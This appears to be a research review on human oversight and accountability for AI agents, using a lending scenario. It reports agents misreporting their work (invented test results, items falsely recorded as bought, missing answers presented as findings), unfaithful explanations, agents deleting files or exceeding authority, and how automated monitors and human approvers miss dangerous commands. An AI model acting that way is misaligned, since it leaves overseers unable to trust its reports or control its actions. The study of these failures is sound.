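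Most of those systems predate today's generative AI, but the pattern has persisted. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included AI alone, the combination scored 0.35 below whichever did better alone, people or AI. The combination did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although other differences between the experiments could explain this. AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

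Despite these averages, a lender might still want to keep an officer who slightly lowers overall accuracy if that officer prevents the few errors that would ruin a customer. Shabad and Goetze also want a person involved partly so that someone can give reasons. But a company can't assume that adding a person makes decisions more accurate.

### People supervising agents

In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person received input from an AI and then made the final decision. Someone supervising an agent, by contrast, may have to judge the last of many actions without having seen the others. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file, then asks permission to send it to the auditor. The request looks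 harmless unless the reviewer knows the file contains the raw invoices.

They asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of which were unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four displays:

| What reviewers saw | Unsafe requests they approved | Legitimate requests they approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
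| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The difference between the last two displays could be due to chance, since only 20 people used each. Even with the best display, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half the requests in the experiment were unsafe. Reviewers might do worse at work, where unsafe requests are presumably much rarer and people have less reason to expect them.

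Reviewers can also miss errors even when they check diligently. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two of each person's six tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic tests didn't catch. One program, which totalled a customer's charges, ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The researchers had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

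Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They went beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 cases, but many of their extra checks were generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own code. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed the billing error, because the balance should have been zero. Participants' targeted checks produced evidence that could have revealed the defect in only 35 cases, and in five of those they didn't realise what it meant.

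Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no difference. People were more likely to catch a hidden defect straight after the agent had visibly failed, fixing 12 of 24. If the agent completed one task correctly in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. The last figure comes from six people, so it is only weak evidence that a visible failure briefly makes reviewers more alert. Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that people can keep formal responsibility for an agent's work without understanding it well enough to exercise that responsibility.

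Better displays of an agent's work may increase reviewers' confidence more than their accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, one participant believed an entry in the agent's log that three items had been added to a food order, although the browser showed only two. The researchers say the usual practice of describing an agent's steps creates an "illusion of accountability". They then designed an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their judgements were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

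Supervision sometimes helps. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied websites designed to manipulate users, for instance with hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to be manipulated when supervising an agent, although supervising took more mental effort and made them less aware of the tricks. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person working with a team of agents on real experiments caught only 12% to 26% of some agents' errors. But the person could also check whether the results made physical sense, while the agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs.

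Most of this evidence comes from short sessions in which nobody's job or money was at risk. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises research on oversight for relying heavily on artificial checking tasks when it collects evidence at all. An officer who has to answer for a bad refusal might check more carefully than these volunteers, or might be more tired and check less carefully.

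### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's irony to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that supervising an agent requires expertise, sustained attention and an understanding of what the agent has already done, and that people lose all three by relying on agents.

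Studies have found that users mistake fluent writing or the presence of citations for accuracy, and that experienced developers assume code is correct if it passes its tests. Early results also suggest that people have weaker connections between brain regions while writing essays with a language model. Other evidence comes from developers' own accounts of how hard it is to stay engaged.

This evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion. Much of the evidence concerns people who use AI to do their work rather than supervise an agent, and Mitchell and colleagues don't describe any study that measured reviewers' ability before and after months of overseeing agents. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, a researcher's commentary in Tech Policy Press, may offer the closest support. It reports that people who had come to rely on a system's direct answers were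 later worse at noticing even obvious errors.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop in which tired reviewers approve plans that are easy to skim, developers treat the approvals as a sign of success, and agents then learn in training to produce more such plans. The loop is plausible because developers do train models on human feedback, but it is a prediction, not a measured effect.

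They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to adapt. Dissanayake and colleagues' results give the objection some support, since participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. People may therefore get better at reviewing when they learn what they missed. Many reviewers never find out what they missed, and the professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' study complained about this lack of feedback.

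### When a required reviewer does harm

Ben Green argued in a 2022 paper that rules requiring people to oversee government algorithms can do more harm than good. He cites evidence that people cannot reliably do what these rules ask. The rules nevertheless make a flawed system look safe, so an agency can adopt it without fixing its problems. When the system causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the front-line employee who approved the decision. Green would instead make agencies show in advance that the system is suitable and that the proposed oversight works.

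The argument applies equally to a private lender. If its agent refuses loans to too many sound firms, adding an officer who has thirty seconds to review each file might satisfy a regulator but leave most of the errors in place. The officer would then be a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for errors they had little chance to prevent.

The experiments support Green's premise that reviewers miss many errors, and Nyilasy and colleagues' findings make the shift of blame plausible. None of these studies tested whether organisations adopt worse systems because a reviewer is present. Green's argument also doesn't show that removing the reviewer would be better, since a flawed system with no reviewer might do more damage. It is mainly an objection to treating the reviewer's presence as proof that a system is safe.

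### Conditions under which review works

Defenders of human review can reply that many of these reviewers had little chance of catching errors. Review is more likely to work when people have few cases, enough time, relevant expertise, information that doesn't come from the machine, and the power to refuse. The evidence is stronger for some of these conditions than for others.

Good evidence supports giving reviewers independent information. Douer and Meyer's model implies that a reviewer without it can add very little, and reviewers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment approved fewer unsafe requests when they could see the user's instructions and a record of the agent's actions. But the information has to be easy to use, since students in Skitka's experiment could see accurate gauges and still followed wrong instructions.

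Expertise helped the programmers and the people identifying birds, but it didn't help the experienced recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study when they had a better AI. It is therefore more useful to compare the reviewer's skill with the AI's than to compare senior staff with junior staff.

The evidence on time is weaker. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, but some of the difference may be time spent fixing the defect. On the number of cases, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reports that some users who face hundreds of approval requests in a session switch to a mode that allows everything. This is an extreme result of approval fatigue, the decline in attention as requests accumulate.

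Giving each officer few cases and plenty of time is expensive, and it cancels much of the saving that led the lender to use an agent. A lender could afford it for a small number of refusals, such as those that would force a business to close, but someone would have to identify those cases reliably. If the agent identifies them, the officer will never see the refusals that it wrongly classifies as routine.

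None of these experiments directly tested the power to refuse, because participants could reject a recommendation without upsetting a manager or missing a target. Gaudeul and colleagues' interviews suggest that such pressures matter, since professionals saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. Leib and colleagues' results suggest that an officer who wrongly overrules the agent will be treated more harshly, which gives officers a good reason to approve whatever it recommends.

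## Comparisons of human and automated decisions

If a loan officer is worse than an AI agent at judging applications, having the officer review the agent's decisions can produce more mistakes than leaving the agent alone, which gives the lender a reason to drop the review. The strongest case for delegation combines this argument with the fact that a company can test software for bias and error in ways it can't test an employee.

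### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The firms adopted it at different times across 131 locations, so the researchers could compare hiring with and without it. Workers hired with the test stayed in the job about 15% longer.

In a study by Hoffman and colleagues, a hiring test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers were free to ignore it. Managers who made many exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant over a green one, ended up with workers who left sooner, even when they had similar applicants to choose from. If managers usually made exceptions because they had noticed something in the interview that the test couldn't measure, those who made many should have ended up with better workers. The researchers conclude that managers often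 overruled the test out of bias or error.

Job tenure is only one part of job performance, and a few managers may overrule a test well even if most don't. But the result makes it hard to defend letting managers overrule tests without checking how their exceptions turn out.

### Bail decisions and outcomes nobody sees

Judges make a similar prediction when they decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) trained an algorithm on records of more than half a million New York City defendants to predict who would fail to return to court. In their simulations, jailing the riskiest defendants first could have cut the number in jail by about 40% with no increase in crime, which in this study mainly meant missed court dates. Technotrends' *Reducing Crime with AI* adds that this approach would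 have reduced the disproportionate jailing of Black and Hispanic defendants.

Judges' bail decisions are hard to compare with an algorithm's because nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court if released. Judges may have jailed some people for reasons that don't appear in the file, such as threatening behaviour in court. Released defendants with the same record would then be safer than the jailed ones, and an algorithm that learned only from the released would underestimate the risk of releasing the others. Economists call this the selective labels problem.

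Kleinberg and colleagues partly addressed the lack of outcomes for jailed defendants by comparing strict and lenient judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100. The algorithm picks ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. The researchers know whether the remaining 80 missed court, because the lenient judge released them. If fewer of them did so than of the strict judge's 80, the algorithm chose better than the strict judge. The numbers released have to match because a judge who jails more people will usually have fewer missed court dates, regardless of skill.

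This method can't show what would happen if the algorithm released people whom even lenient judges had jailed. The 40% estimate includes such people, so it depends on assuming they would have behaved much like released defendants with similar records. The estimate also comes from a simulation, and real judges might not have followed the algorithm.

The judges' main problem seems to have been inconsistency. When Kleinberg and colleagues trained another algorithm to predict the judges' decisions, they found that the judges treated noise as useful information. Mullainathan, one of the researchers, says that in criminal justice more widely, similar defendants get different treatment from different judges, and from the same judge on different days.

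A lender, like a court, sees the outcomes of only some of its decisions. It learns which borrowers default, but not whether a firm it refused would have repaid. Its agent could make loans that rarely default while turning away hundreds of sound firms. The lender could find out by lending to a small random sample of the firms its agent would refuse, though it would lose some of that money.

### An AI that interviews and a person who hires

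Both of those studies concern statistical rules. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested a voice agent built on a language model, with real applicants for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The recruitment firm received 70,884 applications. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), 67,056 were eligible for the experiment, and the main comparison covers the 53,660 that the researchers randomly assigned to a human or an AI interviewer. The other eligible applicants could choose their type of interviewer. In every case, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the applicant's test scores and made the hiring decision.

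Applicants interviewed by the AI received an offer in 9.73% of cases, compared with 8.70% for those interviewed by a person, a relative increase of 12%. Those interviewed by the AI were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to still be in it after a month. The firm's recruiters had expected the AI to do worse.

About two-thirds of the increase in starts came from the extra offers. Among people who accepted an offer, those interviewed by the AI were 6% more likely to start. The share who started should have fallen if recruiters had merely lowered their standards. Jabarian and Henkel think the AI drew out more relevant information, although the measured difference was small. It covered the required topics comprehensively in 42% of its interviews, against 39% for human interviewers. Applicants reported gender discrimination about half as often with the AI (3.30% against 5.98%).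 However, 5% ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and the agent had technical trouble in 7% of cases.

The recruiters had conducted the human interviews they judged but not the AI's, which could explain some of the difference in how they scored applicants. After the study, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment firm.

The experiment is good evidence for delegating interviews, but it can't show whether the AI would have chosen better employees, because people made every hiring decision. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) describe such agents as a technology for collecting information. A rejected applicant can still ask a recruiter for reasons, but the recruiter knows only the answers to questions the agent selected.

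### Testing software for discrimination

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, a 2018 article by Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein, argues for inspecting automated decisions. If a woman suspects that a loan officer refused her because of her sex, the officer can deny it and may not know whether it is true. Nobody can test this reliably by showing the officer the same file again with a man's name on it.

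An investigator can do this with a scoring algorithm, and for every past application. The article distinguishes the screener, which is software that scores each applicant, from the trainer, which is software that builds the screener from past data. The people who set up the trainer chose which outcome to predict, which information to use, and which past cases to learn from. Each choice can introduce discrimination, and an investigator can examine each one. For instance, a lender that trained its algorithm to copy past officers' approvals would reproduce the officers' prejudices, whereas one that trained it on repayments might not.

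The investigator can also measure how much accuracy the lender would lose by treating two groups more equally. A manager who claimed that fairness would reduce accuracy too much would then have to give a figure for the loss.

An investigator can run these tests only if the lender keeps the data and software and has to hand them over, which is why the article calls for regulation. The investigator also has to compare results across whole groups, because an algorithm can discriminate through details that correlate with sex, such as a gap in employment, and swapping the applicant's sex alone would miss this.

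### From a scoring rule to an agent

A scoring rule gives the same file the same score every time, but an agent built on a language model may refuse a file once and approve it the next time. Running the file once with each name therefore can't show whether the name affected the decision. The investigator has to run it many times with each name and compare refusal rates.

Running an agent on the same file many times to test for bias is affordable. Suppose it refuses the file 12% of the time under one name and 9% under another. With 100 runs under each name, the standard error of the difference (roughly, how far chance alone would typically move it) is about 4.3 percentage points, so the 3-point gap could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 runs each, the standard error is about 1.4 points, and the gap is probably real. Human officers are also inconsistent, as the bail study found, but no one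 can test an officer on the same file 1,000 times.

Tools are a bigger obstacle. The agent that confused an applicant with an insolvent company got its information from a web search. If an investigator changes the name on the file, the search results also change, and they may have changed since the original decision. The lender could store the pages the agent read and replay them, but an agent that took a different first step would request pages the lender had not stored.

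The part of the argument about the trainer applies least well to language models. A lender that uses one didn't choose the training data and usually can't examine it, and the developer didn't train the model specifically to predict loan repayments. An investigator can still read the lender's instructions to the agent, but those may explain little of what the agent does.

Unlike a scoring rule, an agent can explain its decision in plain language, but the explanation may be false. In a 2023 experiment, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models sample questions arranged so that the right answer was always "A". The models then tended to pick "A" on new questions, even when it was wrong, and justified it with reasoning that almost never mentioned the pattern. Researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, found in 2025 that newer models trained to reason step by step also often did not mention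 hints that had influenced their answers.

People also misreport their reasons. The 2018 argument relies on changing the input and watching the result, not on stated reasons, so it still holds for finding patterns across many decisions, provided the lender can recreate the conditions. The agent's advantage is much smaller for a single refusal, which is what the firm's owner wants to know about. Repeated runs might show that the news report made refusal more likely, but an officer who had read the file could at least be questioned about the report.

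### Agents that run shops

Two companies have let AI agents run a business, which requires many kinds of decision at once. Anthropic first had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office, managing stock and setting prices. The shop lost money, partly because employees persuaded the agent to sell tungsten cubes at a loss. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools, in which loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

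One of the most useful changes was requiring the agent to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Adding a second agent as its manager helped much less. The manager approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it denied. Anthropic points out that the two agents shared blind spots because they ran on the same model. A lender that uses one agent to check another could have the same problem.

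The agents also made mistakes that could have had legal consequences. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the future price of onions, which a 1958 US law forbids. The shopkeeper also offered someone a security job at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to hire anyone. Employees stepped in both times. The shopkeeper could not pay suppliers itself, so every purchase had to go through a person.

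Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the trial, has since given agents more freedom. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that an agent called Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna hired staff, but made scheduling mistakes and placed large, unnecessary orders. At a café in Stockholm, an agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, according to Andon Labs' account in Willison (2026), *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*.

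By June 2026 the company's co-founder Lukas Petersson said of the vending machine business, "I don't actually think humans can do much better" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). The same article describes a less successful trial at Fortune magazine, where an agent bought supplies for a conference. The agent refused to obtain firearms and wasn't fooled by a forged letter, but it lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and then ordered everything the night before the conference. The false records are worrying if agents' own notes are to be used to hold a company to account.

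Petersson has a stake in the claim, and neither company reports comparing its agent with a person running the same shop. The trials show that agents can do much of a shopkeeper's work, but not that they do it better than a person would. The trials also leave somebody answerable. Lichtenberg reports that Luna's two full-time workers are legally employees of Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay.

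### Agents on office work

Epoch AI, a research group, compared agents with people using its own staff's work. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task.

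Newer models came out within weeks, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong et al., 2026) gives the results for November. Epoch tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. None met its employee standard, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. Work below that standard can still be useful, but Hong and colleagues point out that a person has to check it and fix each mistake.

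In October, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but gave them too little room to respond, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a finding about the models. This matters for accountability because a lending agent that couldn't open a firm's accounts might similarly report that the firm had no income.

These results are consistent with the studies of hiring and bail. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones, and predicting who will miss a court date is a very clearly defined task. Epoch has already handed over one task, making basic charts, because a model usually got it right the first time. The case for delegation is therefore strongest for narrow decisions that a company makes thousands of times and can check against results, and weaker for an agent that has to decide what to investigate.

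### What a better average settles

Suppose a lender's officers wrongly refuse 80 of every 1,000 sound firms and its agent wrongly refuses 50. The lower error rate is a strong reason to use the agent, and a manager could cite it when defending the choice to a regulator. A lender that keeps its officers is also accountable for the 30 extra sound firms it turns away in every 1,000.

But the agent and the officers don't refuse the same firms. If the agent's mistakes are unrelated to the officers', about 46 of its 50 wrongly refused firms would have got a loan from an officer. The agent's higher average accuracy doesn't explain these refusals or establish who will correct them. Goetze made the same point about accurate systems that still sometimes fail. The lender can consistently say that it was right to use the agent and that it owes each of these firms an explanation and a second review.

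An agent's errors are also more likely to repeat. If it confuses companies with similar names, it may do so for every applicant with a common name, whereas a careless officer's mistakes affect only that officer's files. Masley argues that repetition makes the fault easier to find and lets the lender fix it everywhere at once, but this is true only if someone is looking for it and refused firms can complain.

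Someone also has to decide what "better" means. Hoffman and colleagues measured how long workers stayed, and the bail study mainly counted missed court dates. A lender that judged its agent only by defaults would leave out the 50 wrongly refused firms, and the person who chose that measure should have to defend it.

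## Records, interviews and surveys from workplaces

Evidence from workplaces is messier than the experiments on human review, but it concerns people doing their own jobs. Software records show what these people did but not why. Interviews can explain why, though usually for only a few people. Surveys collect opinions from many more people, and their impressions of what their organisations do.

### Programmers supervising a coding agent

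The most detailed records come from programmers, who were the first to use AI agents at work on a large scale. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on the use of Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions of experience used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

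More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

Anthropic interprets the two trends together to mean that beginners supervise by checking each action beforehand, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The technology news site The Decoder is less favourable, reporting that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the figures, since interruptions nearly doubled but users still left about 91% of turns alone.

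The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of vigilance than it looks, because someone who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing permission. Interrupting is mainly useful to people who no longer approve each action. Anthropic had its model Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical information or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users who interrupt for these reasons are evidently paying attention, but the study didn't measure whether they stopped harmful actions.

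Anthropic's study doesn't prove that people become more trusting with experience. The approval figures cover users who joined after 19 September 2025 and were published five months later. Anyone with 750 sessions had therefore averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start. Anthropic acknowledges that the default setting could also explain part of the shift, because everyone began by approving each action.

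Lighter supervision may have done little harm. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks, as judged by Claude, doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The company concludes that rules should focus on whether people can monitor the agent and intervene, rather than require them to approve every action.

That is reasonable for programming, where people can test code before releasing it and usually undo a mistake. It works less well for the lender, because an officer can't stop a refusal letter that has already gone out. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions, mostly by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible (Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer). An agent that read 99 documents and then sent one refusal would have a similar rate,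 even though the refusal is the only step that affects the firm.

In the same sample, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex ones. These figures are upper limits because Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded a person as involved when no one was. Almost half of the actions were software engineering. Finance and customer service each accounted for no more than a few per cent, so the records provide little evidence about decisions such as loans and refunds.

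### What a high approval rate means

Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approve 93% of Claude Code's requests for permission, but gives no sample, period or method. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the rate at 97%, also without describing the sample.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because if 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. Users also reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes, so they don't approve everything. A plan is probably easier to judge than a technical command, and it concerns what the user wants. A lender might likewise get better scrutiny by asking officers to approve the agent's plan for assessing a firm instead of every search, although a sensible plan would not have revealed the mix-up of names.

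To test vigilance directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, they received a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The company then gave the same commands to "auto mode", an automated check in which an AI model blocks risky actions. Its figures imply these results:

| | Automated check blocked the command | Automated check allowed it |
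|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the automated check caught 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is consistent with approval fatigue. Requiring approval from both the tester and the automated check would have stopped only six more commands than the check alone.

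The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less reason to care what happened to it. The automated check had also done worse on real cases. Anthropic reported in an earlier engineering post that the check missed 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The company concedes there that replacing careful manual approval with the check is "arguably a regression".

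Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is less convincing than the one with testers, because users chose how to supervise the agent and the two groups may have differed in other ways. It also left out sessions that the systems hadn't flagged.

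In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for most of its subscribers, though not at first for large organisations. Programmers who keep this default may never know that a harmful command ran, whereas those who approve commands themselves have a chance to read them first. After an accident, a programmer could argue that Anthropic built the check and chose the default, and Anthropic could reply that it still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes. There is fairly good evidence that the check catches more of the dangerous commands, but that doesn't settle who should be held accountable for those it misses.

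Some users decide what to review based on who else it affects. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a promotional article, describes an engineer called Kai who uses the automated check for all the code he writes. When the agent comments on other teams' code on his behalf, he reviews each item himself. A lender could similarly let its agent read accounts freely but require approval before it sends letters.

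### Reports of damaged files

Usage records rarely show what happens when supervision fails. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. Most came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. Of the 290, 158 described confirmed harm, such as an agent wiping a drive. The rest described security attacks that someone had demonstrated, or weaknesses not yet known to have caused harm.

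The researchers concluded that inadequate user review contributed to the problem in 105 reports. In 80 of them, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, so nobody had reviewed the harmful action. In 31, including six of those 80, the request for approval didn't make clear what the action would do. For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains.

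These users are not equally to blame. Someone who turns off approvals knowingly takes a risk, much like the manager who let the lending agent send refusals unchecked. One programmer disabled an agent's protection against deleting files so it could remove duplicates, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. A user who approves an obscure command, however, may lack the knowledge that most philosophers require for moral responsibility, even though the log records their approval.

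Faults elsewhere were more common. The researchers identified weaknesses in the software around the model in 218 reports and mistakes by the model in 168, and many reports involved both. The agents' own accounts were also unreliable. Among the reports that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing were wrong in 68% and gave a false account, such as invented test results, in 11%.

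The study's reports are evidence of how supervision breaks down, but they can't show how often it does. People post about a deleted project, but they have no reason to post when a reviewer prevents a deletion. The reports also leave out harm that nobody noticed.

### Three roles for AI at work

Programmers often choose how closely to supervise an agent and suffer from its mistakes themselves. Many other employees work with a system that someone else chose and deal with the people it affects. Lee and colleagues interviewed 16 people in the United States, including the five bank employees who passed on automated loan decisions, six doctors, and five people whose work involved scheduling, hiring or other management systems. Each interview took place at the person's workplace, lasted about an hour and a half, and included a demonstration of the system.

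From these interviews, the researchers identified three roles for AI:

| AI's role | Example | Who decides | What the worker has to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | A system flags a possible problem on a scan | The doctor | The doctor's own judgement |
| Arbiter | An underwriting system refuses a loan | The system | A decision the worker didn't make |
| Manager | A system assigns work to restaurant staff or recommends a candidate | Usually the system, because people expect its output to stand | Any departure from the system's output |

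The doctors kept the decision and the responsibility for it. They wanted the system to warn them when its advice might be unreliable, such as when a scan didn't resemble its training data. Experienced doctors wanted brief signals they could check quickly, while trainees needed fuller explanations to learn from.

Lee and colleagues call the bank employees "explainers-of-record" because customers expected them to account for the system's decisions. One loan officer described two friends in very similar situations, only one of whom got a loan. The officer could only apologise. Employees wanted to tell refused customers what to change to get a different decision, but the system often gave employees too little information to do so.

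Two of the bankers also described customers whose bankruptcies had followed a medical insurance problem or a natural disaster. Their experience suggested that the system had not properly considered these circumstances, but they could do little to add the information or change the result. This is worse than being unable to explain a refusal, because an employee who can't reopen a decision can't act on a customer's good objection.

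The AI systems in the manager role are harder to classify as assistive or decisive. A recruiting director said that colleagues usually followed the system's recommendation, and that anyone who disagreed had to explain why to the team. The employer could truthfully say that people made its hiring decisions, but requiring an explanation only from those who disagreed would discourage people from overruling the system.

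Staff at a restaurant chain had similar trouble questioning their schedules. One wondered why the system always put the same colleague at the bar, and whether speed was the reason. Explaining a single shift would not have answered this, because the complaint was about a pattern. The same worker missed talking to managers and colleagues, which happened much less now that the system assigned the work.

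Following such systems can have advantages, however. A supply chain analyst complained that when people ignore the system's output, "it breaks everything for everyone else". A schedule may not be much use if anyone can override it. One bank manager said that the underwriting system did the bank's former work much faster and in larger quantities. Neither advantage requires the employer to keep its reasons from staff or to leave them without a way to report exceptions.

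Sixteen interviews can't show how common any of this is. Lee and colleagues chose the three sectors because they differ, and each role came almost entirely from one sector. The bankers' difficulties might therefore come from banking rather than from having a system make the final decision. The researchers also didn't interview the managers who bought the systems, the engineers who built them or the customers.

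The systems included underwriting, scheduling and scan-reading software, and the researchers' definition covered systems that follow fixed rules. Most were not AI agents in the sense of software that chooses its own steps. The interviews date from 2024 or earlier, since the researchers published other findings from the same sessions that year. An agent might make the bankers' position easier, because they could ask it for reasons in plain language. It could also make their position worse if those reasons were false, as language models' reasons sometimes are.

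### The duty to explain in other industries

A longer study found something similar in banking, recruitment and biotechnology. According to SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026), Anne-Sophie Mayer, Elmira van den Broek and Tomislav Karačić reported in the July 2026 Harvard Business Review, after several years of fieldwork, that employers expect workers to "communicate, justify, and defend the AI-generated decisions they did not make".

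Because the pattern appeared in three industries, it is less likely to be specific to lending. Fieldwork over several years can also show how a job changes, which a single interview can't. Mayer and colleagues found that the duty to explain the AI's answers tended to turn into pressure to accept them when workers couldn't keep learning from the people they explained them to.

Explaining a decision may not always make someone more accountable for it. A loan officer who hears a customer's objections, learns from them and can pass them on may become better at spotting the system's mistakes. But an officer who only has to defend the system's refusals may get better at defending them, even when they are wrong. Employers might avoid this by judging staff on the errors they report as well as on how smoothly they handle complaints.

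### Agents without an owner

The people who run companies' AI policies worry instead that nobody may know who is in charge of an agent. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten AI governance specialists at companies that were expanding their use of agents. Simple tools now let employees without technical training build their own agents. Some companies have ended up with thousands, many of them unmonitored.

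An agent often runs with all the permissions of the employee who created it. One interviewee, who worked in healthcare, explained how this could expose medical records. If an employee who is allowed to see patients' records creates an agent and shares it with a colleague who isn't, the colleague can use it to reach the records. Both employees may have done nothing unusual, and the company may never have decided to allow the access.

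Interviewees also feared that agents would keep giving themselves tasks when no identifiable person could switch them off. Regulators tend to hold the deployer responsible, but interviewees said deployers struggle to supervise every agent and its decisions. A company that lets everyone deploy agents creates a problem of many hands. It can still answer as an organisation, but it would have trouble finding out what happened.

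These interviews are evidence of what specialists fear, but Elsayed and Jones don't report how often such failures have occurred. They work for Credo AI, which sells software for AI governance, so they have a commercial interest in the problem. They also don't explain how they chose their interviewees.

In a separate survey, Elsayed and Jones asked 370 executives what would make them trust an agent's decisions. About 80% rated automatic safeguards that block policy violations as critical or highly critical, and 76% said the same of records that trace an agent's reasoning and sources. For human oversight of high-impact decisions, Elsayed and Jones report only the 40% who rated it highly critical. Because that figure leaves out executives who rated oversight critical, it doesn't show that executives care less about oversight than about automatic safeguards.

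### Executives on how much they have delegated

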